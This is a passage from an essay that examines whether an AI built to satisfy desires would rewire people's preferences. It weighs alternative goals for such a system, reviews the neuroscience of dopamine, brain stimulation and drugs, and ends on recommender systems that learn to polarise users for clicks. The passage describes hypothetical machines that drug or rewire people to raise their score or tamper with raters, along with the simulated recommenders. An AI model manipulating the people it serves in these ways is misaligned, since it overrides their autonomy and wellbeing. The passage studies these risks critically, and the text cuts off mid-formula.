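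People manage to understand one another, so they must be using more than behaviour and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call the additional information normative assumptions, such as shared beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Human writing contains many examples of people making such judgements, so training a language model on it may make the problem manageable in practice. Somebody still has to decide that the AI should rely on those judgements, including when people disagree about them.

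Looking inside the brain could also help, as Muehlhauser and Helm hoped. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, he is behaving confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want his money and be relying on her good odds. Or she may be trying to seduce him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. These opposite goals lead to the same decision. An observer could tell which goal she has by seeing whether her brain was calculating the odds or reading Bob's manner, but only if the observer already knew what the different parts of her brain represented.

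An appendix to the paper applies the same analysis to an AI that overrides people's desires with propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. Suppose the woman wants the sea until the AI drugs her, and then acts as if she wants the armchair. Her behaviour fits two descriptions equally well. In the first, she acts rationally throughout, but wants the armchair whenever she is drugged. In the second, she wants the sea throughout, and the drug has taken control of her behaviour. Most people would prefer the second description.

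Armstrong and Mindermann then suppose that the AI also thinks the second description is far more likely. Even this may not protect her. If the AI gives a 1% chance to the description in which she really wants the armchair, replacing her desire would raise the expected score only if the new one were worth more than 400 points, since 0.01 × 400 − 1 = 3. But a free drug that left her love of the sea intact and added an intense love of humming would raise the expected score even if that chance were tiny. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance that God exists makes belief worthwhile, because the reward would be so great.

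Certainty about her desires wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose the AI knows that she wants to move to the sea, but she is so indecisive that half the time she would back out, at no loss. Leaving her mind alone is then worth 1.5 points on average. Giving her a drug that made her go through with the move would be worth 2, even after subtracting 1 point for the drug. The AI would be altering her brain to serve the desire she already had. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served people's preferences would take control away from anyone irrational, and note that their mathematics doesn't yet include "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

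A designer using a path-specific objective could treat her indecision as delicate too, which would remove the AI's reason to use the drug. But the AI would then also gain nothing from a patient conversation that helped her make up her mind.

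## Replacing desire satisfaction with another goal

Some philosophers and AI researchers think desire satisfaction is the wrong goal for a machine, however carefully a designer chooses which desires count and when. A good friend would talk through a decision with someone whichever way she was leaning, because the friend cares about her and not about how many of her desires are satisfied.

Any replacement has to be tested in the same way, by asking what a very powerful machine would do if it carried out the goal literally. Muehlhauser and Helm lacked the space to test many theories. One they left out was perfectionism, the view that a good life develops human capacities such as courage and practical wisdom.

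### Pleasure instead of desire

Pleasure does at least as badly as desire satisfaction as a goal for AI. Muehlhauser and Helm draw on neuroscientists who hold that pleasure is not a sensation. On this account, the taste of chocolate is a pattern of brain activity that becomes pleasant only when small regions called hedonic hotspots add further activity, known as the "pleasure gloss".

If a programmer defined pleasure this way, a machine told to maximise it could add as much gloss as possible to every sensation people have. A wasp sting would feel as good as a favourite song. The woman could go on wanting to live by the sea and never get there, because her desires would have no effect on the score.

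A programmer might instead define pleasure as any reward signal, whether in a brain or a computer. The machine would then have no particular reason to involve people. It could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny digital minds, each with its reward signal at the maximum.

Muehlhauser and Helm take our dislike of such worlds, and the refusal to enter Nozick's tank, as signs that we value things besides pleasure. Pleasure also has a practical disadvantage as a goal because it has no equivalent of the fixed target. Later pleasure counts in full, however the machine produced it.

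### Goods that count whether or not anyone wants them

A machine whose goal was an objective list of goods would get no direct reward for rewiring people's desires. *Positive Alignment*, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, lists meaningful relationships, personal autonomy, significant accomplishments and a deep understanding of oneself and the world as typical entries. The woman gains none of these by coming to love her armchair. A machine that maximised such goods would score close to zero if it left everyone content on the ground.

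The machine might still change people's desires as a means to its new goal. Suppose a man has no interest in friendship. The machine could spend years introducing him to people he might like, or it could alter his brain once so that he craved company. It would alter his brain if that took fewer resources. He would probably lead a fuller life than someone lying on the ground, but he would have had no more say in the change.

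A machine that interpreted its goal literally could also satisfy the wording of an entry but miss its point. It could implant a million facts about the positions of grains of sand in someone's mind and count them as understanding. Courage requires danger, so a machine that maximised courageous acts might start fires for people to run into. A better definition could exclude these cases, but the designer would have to foresee every other shortcut too.

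Giving an AI several goods to pursue helps a little, since a shortcut to one doesn't provide the others. *Positive Alignment* recommends this, and warns that a system trained on a single stand-in for wellbeing may distort the lives it is meant to improve, which can include struggle and even suffering. But if the system adds the goods together, it has a reason to neglect whichever is hardest to provide.

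Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, proposes a goal that limits such trades. The paper is about an economy where AI can do a large share of valuable intellectual work. Ruan doubts that people's choices will always show what benefits them, because AI systems can persuade the people they serve, and so become very good at satisfying wants the systems helped create. If the woman chooses her armchair every morning after the machine has changed her, her choice is poor evidence that she is flourishing.

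Ruan would instead measure value by how much something adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. At critical thresholds, a gain in one respect can't make up for a loss in another. For example, no amount of comfort would compensate for too little agency, so the machine could not meet its goal just by keeping people content.

However, capabilities alone would not protect the woman, because after the rewiring she could still move to the sea but would never want to. Ruan also requires that value preserve agency, and that condition would have to rule out the rewiring. Ruan deliberately gives no formula. Ruan thinks people should first settle whose flourishing counts, where the thresholds lie and who may legitimately decide, so that an equation doesn't hide those choices.

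### Caring about a person for her own sake

In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Prinzing suggests telling the machine to love humanity. He means the love found between close friends and family, along with compassion for people in need. Psychologists have found that people in several cultures associate love with trust, caring, honesty, friendship and respect. Concern for the other person's wellbeing for their own sake seems to be essential. When researchers described a relationship without this concern, people found it contradictory to say that the two loved each other.

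In Prinzing's example, Bea would like a house by the sea. If Abe loves her, he will try to give her one, unless he thinks it would be bad for her. A loving machine would likewise take people's desires seriously without satisfying all of them. It would love everyone equally, so it would not ruin one person because another hated him.

This goal can rule out methods as well as results. Prinzing argues that love comes with constraints and is not a maximising procedure. Someone who killed a healthy man and used his organs to save five others could not plausibly claim to have loved him. By the same reasoning, if Abe rewired Bea's brain to avoid paying for a house, he could hardly say he did it out of love.

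That is an advantage over a list of goods, but it depends on the machine having the right concept of love. Prinzing assumes someone has already solved the problem of getting such concepts into a machine, and admits that we can't spell out how people make loving decisions. His machine would learn partly from examples of loving relationships.

Muehlhauser and Helm distrust teaching a machine ethics from examples. They repeat a story, possibly apocryphal, about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden in a forest. The photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network learned to detect shadows. A machine that studied ordinary couples might similarly learn that love means keeping the other person pleased, because very few of its examples would include someone who could do that by redesigning a partner's brain.

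The machine would also need sensible views about wellbeing. Prinzing considers a religious zealot who believes that converting people by force is good for them. He replies that the zealot is wrong, and that a superintelligence would know more about wellbeing than we do. He adds that theories of wellbeing mostly agree on what is good for people and differ over why.

That is plausible for ordinary lives, but the theories differ sharply about lives that only a very powerful machine could produce. A hedonist might envy the person who enjoys wasp stings, and a simple desire theorist might envy the person who wants only to lie on the ground. An objective list theorist would pity both. If the simple desire theory were true, a machine that cared about the woman's wellbeing might think it kind to make her love her armchair, and only the constraints on acting out of love would protect her from that.

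### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that each AI system should follow norms suited to its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does. They don't ask the AI to settle what a good life is.

A good assistant, as they describe it, doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and stays neutral about which option is best. It lets people's values change through exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects everyone else, so if a user wanted to hurt someone in anger, it might try to calm the user and refuse to help.

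These norms give the AI a reason to talk patiently with the undecided woman, because helping her make up her mind is part of its job, whatever she decides.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already train chatbots this way to some extent, although they describe it as matching human preferences. The people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful each one is, not which they would personally enjoy. Their ratings are therefore evidence about the standard that the chatbot is being trained to meet.

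A literal optimiser whose goal was to get high ratings as an assistant would still have a reason to cheat by changing the raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would avoid building such a machine. They accept reward maximisation only for systems with a narrow scope, and deny that a rational agent has to maximise a single utility function. This gives designers a reason to build something else, but it doesn't refute Muehlhauser and Helm's prediction about a powerful maximiser.

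The norms also need interpretation. To follow a norm against manipulating people, an assistant needs a way to tell what counts as manipulation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate changes in someone's values from illegitimate ones.

### Limits on how preferences may change

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran try to set such limits mathematically in *Constructive Alignment*. Their AI still maximises an estimate of the person's wellbeing over time, which includes both objective goods and satisfied preferences, but it may use only policies that meet five conditions. The table applies these conditions to the woman after a machine has made her love her armchair.

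| Condition | What it requires | Does the rewired woman's case meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her urges, goals, commitments and values don't conflict too much | Yes, if they all favour the armchair |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, she doesn't strongly wish things had gone differently | Yes, she is glad |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to what they would have been under a baseline policy | No, if the baseline is leaving her alone |
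| Epistemic integrity | The AI doesn't make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate | Yes, if it told her what it was doing |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is of her preferences, the more it keeps her options open | Yes, once it is sure of her new desire |

Rewiring someone's desires can even make some of the conditions easier to meet. If a person has only one desire, nothing conflicts with it and the AI has little left to be unsure about. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as scoring by the person's final rating, because the AI may have shaped the person who looks back. Before any rewiring, the AI's uncertainty about what the woman wants would count against changing her desires, but bounded influence provides most of the protection.

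To apply that condition, the AI compares her preferences under its own policy π with her preferences under the baseline π₀. At step *t*, the gap between them is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

where θₜ is her preference state, E is its average over the ways things might go, and *d* is a measure of distance. The AI must satisfy both

Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ B and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ_max at every step

so B is a budget for its total influence, and δ_max caps the gap at any one time.

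Suppose *d* is just the difference in how strongly she wants to live by the sea, on a scale from 0 to 10. Reducing the desire from 8 to 0 would make *d* equal 8, so a cap of 2 would rule it out. A goal with this cap is a clear improvement on goals that don't account for how much the AI has changed someone.

However, welcome changes also count against the budget for as long as they last. If an AI tutor makes a student permanently 1 point fonder of Greek, and each step is a day, that change will use up a budget of 100 in 100 days. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline in education might be a human tutor instead of no tutor. The student would probably have come to like Greek with a human tutor too, so the difference from the baseline would be smaller.

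The formula also compares averages, which leaves a loophole. Suppose the woman's desire for the sea has strength 5, and the AI tosses a coin to decide whether to raise it to 9 or lower it to 1. The average is still 5, so the measured influence is zero, although her desire is sure to change. The AI could gain from this if people with strong feelings either way were easier to serve than undecided people. The designer could close the loophole by measuring the change in each possible outcome before averaging.

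Even without the loophole, the condition would only limit how far a maximiser could push people. The maximiser would still have a reason to use its budget on whichever permitted changes raised its score most. The protection therefore depends heavily on the numbers and the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these involve value judgements. They also note that how people would be if left alone is a poor baseline when their existing preferences come from something like addiction.

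### Paternalism and who decides

Preference theorists can object that a machine with any of these replacement goals may overrule what a person wants. It might keep sending the man who doesn't want friends to dinner parties for his own good. This is worse than meddling by a person, who bothers only a few neighbours. Over a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, according to *Positive Alignment*, so one developer's idea of a good life could affect them all.

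The complaint about paternalism is weaker when it comes from someone who would have the machine satisfy desires that it can change. A paternalist who kept the woman at home would at least leave her wanting the sea and able to complain, whereas the desire-satisfying machine would make her stop wanting it, and her contentment would count as a success. To object consistently, the preference theorist has to say which desires are really hers, perhaps her earlier desires or an idealised set.

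Prinzing answers that autonomy is itself an important part of wellbeing, so a machine that loved people would be very reluctant to impose a foreign idea of the good on them. But if Bea wants the house and the machine thinks it would make her miserable, the machine decides how much weight to give her autonomy against other considerations, and it could still overrule her. An assistant that followed Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' norms would tell her about the damp and the long drive to work, then leave the decision to her.

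*Positive Alignment* distinguishes "consented guidance", in which a person authorises a system to help bring her daily actions into line with her larger goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals for her. It compares consented guidance to hiring a lawyer or a doctor, who knows more than the client but leaves the final choice to her. People who want a system that simply follows instructions could have one.

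This answers the charge well when someone has chosen the guidance and still wants it, but less well when they change their mind. Suppose a smoker asks an AI to keep him off cigarettes and then, a week later, orders it to find the nearest shop that sells them. The AI must either resist his current desire or abandon his earlier request. *Positive Alignment* leaves open when a system may resist someone's stated preferences for the sake of their longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing.

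Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by an AI system negotiate its norms. They don't think a simple majority should always win. For instance, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduced copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could have a veto. People who can't agree could each use their own system, provided it did little harm to anyone else. Otherwise, designers could use the norms people would agree on in a hypothetical negotiation. This shares a difficulty with extrapolated desires, since someone has to decide how that negotiation would go.

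Developers have asked the public how AI models should behave. *Positive Alignment* describes a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about a thousand demographically representative people draft principles for a language model. The resulting model showed less social bias and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed some of its published rules for how its models behave. The company still made the final decisions, and it rejected other proposals as too risky, including one to allow erotica.

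Public consultation and individual consent both depend on the AI not having already shaped people's answers. Holding the AI to a goal people chose before they started using it would guard against that, but it would lock them into that goal even after they learned what living with the AI was like.

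## Does altering the dopamine system satisfy desires?

In the examples so far, the machine could replace the woman's love of the sea with a love of her armchair whenever that raised its score. Muehlhauser and Helm expected such a machine to work through the dopaminergic reward system, which they thought implements human desire. They cited the philosopher Timothy Schroeder and neuroscientists including Kent Berridge in support. Schroeder and Berridge both connect dopamine with desire but disagree about what it does. On both views, releasing more dopamine is not the same as satisfying more desires.

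### What dopamine neurons signal

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) tries to explain surprising recordings from monkeys. A monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of its dopamine neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on instead, and the juice had no effect on them. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped well below its usual rate at exactly the moment the juice was due.

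Schultz and colleagues proposed that these neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. They took the formula from a method for training computers:

δ(*t*) = r(*t*) + γV(*t* + 1) − V(*t*)

Here r(*t*) is the reward at time *t*, and V(*t*) is the total reward the animal expects from that time on. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the juice is worth 10 and γ is 1.

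| What happens | Reward now | Expected from here on | Expected before | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An untrained monkey gets juice | 10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| A trained monkey sees the light | 0 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| A trained monkey gets the juice | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A trained monkey gets no juice | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The monkey also learns from the error. If it raises its expectation of juice by half of each error, the expectation goes from 0 to 5 to 7.5, and the error shrinks from 10 to 5 to 2.5.

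When the trained monkey gets the juice it worked for, its dopamine neurons don't react, because it expected the juice. Someone who wanted only to lie on the ground, and knew he would be there all day, would likewise have a satisfied desire but no prediction error. A machine that measured satisfaction by counting bursts of dopamine would record no satisfaction for him. It would get a higher count by handing out small treats at random times.

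The bursts also do not show what an animal wants, since the monkeys' neurons responded in much the same way to a piece of apple as to a drop of juice. So what makes the woman's desire a desire for the sea must lie largely outside the dopamine signal, in the parts of her brain that represent the sea and in their connections to the dopamine neurons.

Later work has both supported and complicated the theory. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, rank the basic result among the most replicated in neuroscience. They also describe a test of whether the signal causes learning. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it normally doesn't learn that a sound added to the light also predicts food, because the food is no surprise. When researchers artificially activated the rats' dopamine neurons, the rats did learn to connect the sound with food.

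But dopamine is involved in other kinds of learning too. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues, before those cues were linked to reward. In mice, *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* identified a separate dopamine signal that reinforces repeated actions whether or not they lead to reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to greatly improve the original theory or to abandon it. So a machine that changed dopamine activity throughout someone's brain would probably disturb her habits and her grasp of neutral facts along with her desires.

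### Whether a desire is a state of the reward system

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Schroeder argued that to desire something is to represent it as a reward. In his technical sense, something is a reward if representing it drives the kind of learning just described. On this view, the woman wants to live by the sea because her brain is organised so that representing herself there can help produce a learning signal. Moving to the coast and being pleased about it are normal effects of her desire, but not part of it.

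On this theory, a desire is a lasting arrangement of the reward system, not a burst of activity in it. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, compares a desire to a light bulb, which is there whether or not anyone has switched it on. In the same way, the woman still wants to live by the sea while she is asleep.

Schroeder's theory has an advantage over the common view that a desire is a disposition to act. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. The man doesn't seem to want the radios on, but the common view implies that he does. On Schroeder's theory he doesn't, as long as his reward system doesn't treat a playing radio as a reward.

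However, the theory counts some odd cases as desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) points out that, on this theory, a creature could want sunny days without feeling glad when the sun came out or doing anything to bring it out. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Three Faces of Desire* objects to Schroeder's account of hunger, on which a hungry child reaching for a roll wants it only as a means to keeping her blood sugar and similar quantities at their set levels. The reviewer accepts Schroeder's picture of how the brain selects actions as a well-supported first approximation, but doubts that the states he describes are what we ordinarily call desires.

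Pober also links desire to the reward system, but specifically to the rewards that system predicts. He imagines Homer, who loved a certain chocolate bar as a child. Years later he buys one, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it much too sweet. On the original theory, Homer had not really wanted the bar since childhood. Pober thinks he clearly had, because his reward system predicted that he would enjoy it. If Pober is right, a machine could make the woman want her armchair by changing what her reward system predicts, and she would then be getting what she desired even if sitting in it disappointed her.

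Other philosophers explain desire in terms of feelings. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, holds that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when imagining it. On that view, to create a desire for the armchair, the machine has to make the thought of it pleasant. If a desire is a disposition to act, the machine has to make the woman ready to do whatever she thinks will keep her in the chair. People usually work for the things they like to think about, so a thorough enough change would count as a new desire on any of these theories. A less thorough change might make her unable to leave the chair even though she took no pleasure in the thought of it, and then philosophers would disagree about whether she wanted to be there.

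### Three ways to interfere

"Altering the dopamine system" could mean wireheading, in which the machine stimulates the dopamine neurons directly. That would not satisfy a person's existing desires, such as a father's desire for his daughter to be safe.

Driving the signal might create new desires over time, since it reinforces whatever the person was doing or thinking about. But the person won't necessarily come to want the signal itself. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains this with the example of a child who learns that sweets are rewarding before she learns that certain neurons fire when she eats them. By then she already predicts the reward correctly, so there is no prediction error to make her want the firing, and she goes on wanting sweets.

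The machine could also raise pleasure. The woman might then enjoy every minute in her armchair and still wish she lived by the sea. Most people want pleasure among other things, so this would satisfy one of her desires and leave the others unchanged.

To rewire her, the machine has to change which events her brain treats as rewards. If sitting in the armchair replaced living by the sea as a reward, she would have a new desire, which the machine would then have to satisfy. If someone stole the chair, she would be as frustrated as before, and the machine would have gained nothing. Likewise, people who want only to lie on the ground still need food, warmth and medical care to keep lying there.

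Of the three interventions, only this one produces what the 2012 argument predicts, which is people who want something easy and have it. Most of the evidence writers cite for the power of the reward system concerns the other two.

### Wanting without liking

For years most neuroscientists thought dopamine produced pleasure. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe how they came to reject this view. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. Berridge and his colleagues expected rats without dopamine to stop licking their lips at sugar. They destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in two regions of the rats' brains that are central to reward and movement. The rats never again ate, drank or sought any other reward of their own accord, but when the researchers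 put a sugar solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as usual.

By contrast, stimulating the system made rats work harder for food and eat more of it, but they showed no sign of liking it more. Studies in people have had similar results. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward without reducing how much they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes.

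Berridge therefore distinguishes wanting, the motivational pull towards a thing, from liking, the pleasure taken in it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* defends the theory of the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, who divides the two less sharply. He thinks that a single specification of each reward would have evolved to make animals both seek and enjoy it. If he is right, changing what counts as a reward would usually change wanting and liking together, and the rewired woman would enjoy her armchair as well as want it.

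Wanting in Berridge's sense is also narrower than the kind of desire that matters to a theory of wellbeing. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a salt solution or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said that both were worthless, and often insisted that they were trying each equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. They wanted the cocaine in Berridge's sense, but it would be strange to say that their lives went better each time they got a drug they could not detect and did not think they had chosen.

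The pull can also work against what a person wants on the whole. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, write that an addict's desire for a drug "takes on a life of its own". They add that people who can't control their dopamine system may still have some control over how it affects what they do. A smoker who sincerely wants to quit craves cigarettes and also wants to be rid of the craving. If a machine strengthened the craving and supplied the cigarettes, it would satisfy the first desire and frustrate the second. To leave neither desire frustrated, it would also have to remove his wish to quit, and Berridge's experiments don't show that altering dopamine can do that.

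### Electrodes in the brain

The best-known evidence about the reward system comes from a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner. They put electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to give themselves a brief current. Rats with an electrode in the septal area, near the front of the brain, spent at least three quarters of the session pressing the lever.

Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, writes that such rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever and lost all interest in food, sex and sleep until they died. This account treats several experiments as one. The starvation result comes from work such as a 1965 study by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy, in which rats had one hour a day to choose between pressing a lever for food and pressing one for stimulation. Some ate so little that they starved. The choice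 was artificial, but it shows how strongly rats can prefer stimulation to food.

Yampolskiy also reports a common belief that direct stimulation is the most pleasurable experience possible. Lever pressing by rats can't settle that, because a rat would press for something it wanted whether or not it liked it. People can at least describe the feeling. In 1963, the psychiatrist Robert Heath of Tulane University reported on two patients who could stimulate several places in their own brains. The button one of them pressed most often did not give him the most pleasure. He said it made him feel he was about to recover a memory, which frustrated him.

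In 1972 Charles Moan and Heath tried to change what a young gay man desired by combining brain stimulation with a heterosexual film and, later, an arranged meeting with a woman. In one three-hour session he pressed the stimulation button as many as 1,500 times, and he protested when they disconnected him. He later reported an affair with a woman and further sex with men. No ethics committee would approve this today, and a single case without a comparison can't show that the stimulation changed his desires. It is still more relevant to the argument than the rat experiments, because the aim was to give him a particular new desire and not just to drive the signal.

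Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a case in 1986 in which surgeons had put an electrode in a woman's thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. The electrode also produced erotic sensations, and she began using it all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the device away from her, then demanded it back. On a theory that adds up satisfied urges, the device may have been good for her. But she also wanted to be free of it, and the stimulation did not remove that desire.

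Deep brain stimulation is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, and psychiatrists have tried it in reward areas for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. It can affect what people want to do. Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues (2008) stimulated the nucleus accumbens, a major target of the dopamine neurons, in three people with severe depression. Soon after stimulation began, one said he would like to visit Cologne cathedral, and he went the next day. Another wanted to take up bowling again. These look more like old desires that depression had suppressed than new ones. The treatment is also unreliable. When Darin Dougherty and colleagues (2015) compared real with sham stimulation of a nearby area in 30 people with depression, they found no significant difference after 16 weeks.

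One patient does seem to have acquired a new taste. Mariska Mantione and colleagues (2014) described a man whose doctors treated his obsessive-compulsive disorder by stimulating his nucleus accumbens. He had never cared much about music, though he liked the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. Some months after the treatment began, he heard a Johnny Cash song on the radio, and from then on he listened to almost nothing but Cash's music. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. Johnny Cash records are fairly easy to supply, so this is a small example of the kind of change that would serve an AI's goal of satisfying desires. But nobody chose the singer, and no one has shown how to produce the effect on purpose.

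### Drugs that change what people pursue

Many more people take drugs that act on the dopamine system. Dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine, help people with Parkinson's disease move, but some patients develop new urges. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) studied 3,090 patients at clinics in the United States and Canada, looking for compulsive gambling, buying and sexual behaviour, and for binge eating. Of the patients on an agonist, 17% had at least one of these problems, compared with 7% of the others.

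That survey assessed each patient only once. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 patients for up to five years, and estimated that about half of those who took an agonist developed such a problem in that time, compared with about one in eight of those who never took one. The patients didn't receive the drugs at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. But people without Parkinson's disease who take the same drugs for restless legs can develop the same urges, and the urges often fade when patients stop the drug.

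This is good evidence that a chemical can change what people spend their days pursuing, but much weaker evidence that a machine could use one to make people easy to satisfy. A doctor who prescribes a dopamine agonist can't choose whether the patient starts gambling, starts overeating, or does neither. Compulsive gamblers are also hard to satisfy, and many of them badly want to stop.

Addictive drugs are a little more selective, since they mostly make people want the drug. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated use can make the dopamine system more reactive to the drug and anything associated with it, a change called sensitisation, but this doesn't happen to everyone. They cite estimates that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4% of those who take prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. A plan to change everyone's desires with such a drug would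 therefore fail for most people.

### How precise, lasting and cheap such changes are

Experiments on rats provide the best evidence that researchers can choose what an animal will want. In 2020 Shelley Warlow, Berridge and a colleague used a genetic technique that lets light activate chosen neurons. Whenever a rat approached a metal rod that gave it electric shocks, they activated neurons in its central amygdala, which is closely connected with the reward system. Rats normally learn to avoid such a rod, but these rats came back and touched it repeatedly. If researchers can attach wanting to something painful, a very capable machine could presumably attach it to an ordinary object such as an armchair. However, the method requires inserting a gene into the brain and implanting an optical fibre there, and nobody has used it to redirect a person's desires.

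Robinson and Berridge report that drug-induced sensitisation persists for months or years after drug use stops. Deep brain stimulation, by contrast, usually works only while the current is on. Even when sensitisation persists, drug cravings depend on the surroundings. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically don't crave a cigarette for most of a long flight, but start to want one as the plane nears its destination.

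Prediction errors create a further difficulty for the machine. Suppose it makes the woman's brain expect a reward of 10 from the armchair, but the chair gives her none. If she corrects half of each error, her expectation will fall to 5 after one sitting and to about 1 after three. To keep her expectation high, the machine would have to make the chair rewarding or prevent her from learning. Addiction suggests that preventing this learning is possible, since some people still crave a drug long after they stop expecting to enjoy it.

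Training her with ordinary rewards might also be slow. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* found that mice learned more from each reward when the rewards were further apart, so giving them more rewards in the same period didn't make them learn more overall. If people learn the same way, the machine couldn't speed up her training by rewarding her every few seconds.

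Dopamine agonists are ordinary pills. Deep brain stimulation typically costs tens of thousands of dollars in the United States, which is still less than most houses by the sea, but it carries a small risk of bleeding in the brain and needs maintenance afterwards. However, the comparison in the argument is between meeting a desire and replacing it with a chosen one, and no clinic can replace a desire in that way.

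Muehlhauser and Helm were writing about a machine with far greater powers, so present limits don't refute their argument, but those limits do show how much it assumes. The machine would have to find the connections that make the woman want the sea and change them without damaging her movement or memory. It would have to give her a desire for the armchair that survives her later experience, and remove any wish to be the person she was before. Then it would have to do the same for everyone else, whose brains are all wired a little differently. The evidence doesn't rule this out, but a machine couldn't do it just by producing stronger signals and stronger cravings.

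An AI that couldn't alter a person's dopamine system might still change what they want by talking to them. The man with the electrode in his brain came to love Johnny Cash only after hearing a song on the radio, and most people acquire new tastes through experiences like that without an electrode.

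## Do AI systems change preferences when that raises their score?

Recommender systems and chatbots influence people through what they show or tell them, not through brain surgery or drugs. Researchers have studied whether such systems, when scored on clicks or approval, change people instead of serving them. This research tests whether AI systems respond to the incentive in Muehlhauser and Helm's argument, but it can't show whether a far more powerful machine would change people as drastically as the argument describes.

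A system can change someone's beliefs and behaviour without changing their desires. If a chatbot told the woman who wants to live by the sea that the coast was about to flood, she might believe it and cancel a visit to a cottage, but still want to live by the sea just as much. Most of the studies measure beliefs and behaviour better than they measure desires.

It also matters whether the system changed people's preferences because doing so raised its score. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) propose testing this by asking whether the same system would learn to act differently if it were trained in a world where its actions could not affect people's preferences. If it would, the real system is exploiting its influence, which they call user tampering. Otherwise, any change in people's preferences is a side effect.

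### Simulated recommenders

Carroll and colleagues point out that when a recommender is scored on clicks over time, each click depends on the user's preferences at that moment, which can change. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a small simulation to test whether such a system would learn to change its users. The system recommended 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either a centrist or a right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

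Showing this user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average. But if it made the user 5 percentage points more likely to click on each of 20 later left-wing articles, it would gain one click on average.

The recommender learned to make this trade. It inferred a user's politics in roughly the first quarter of the session. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, and in the second half went back to left-wing ones, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists could not become polarised in the simulation, and the recommender just showed them what they already liked.

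This is user tampering by the proposed test, but Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarisation into their simulation. They based it partly on a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who paid Twitter users to follow an account that shared opposing views. Republicans became more conservative, but the Democrats' slight move to the left was not statistically significant. Tampering also added little to the recommender's score. A simple recommender that picked sources at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever was doing best, scored about as well.

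Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. The users drifted towards tastes that the recommender seemed likely to cater for. Users in some parts of the circle chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. A recommender that planned ahead drew users away from their original tastes and gathered them in one of these parts. A recommender that considered only the next choice pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

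Their remedy is a penalty on induced preference shifts. The recommender loses points if the items users choose appeal to them more than they would have without its influence. For a whole session, the penalty is

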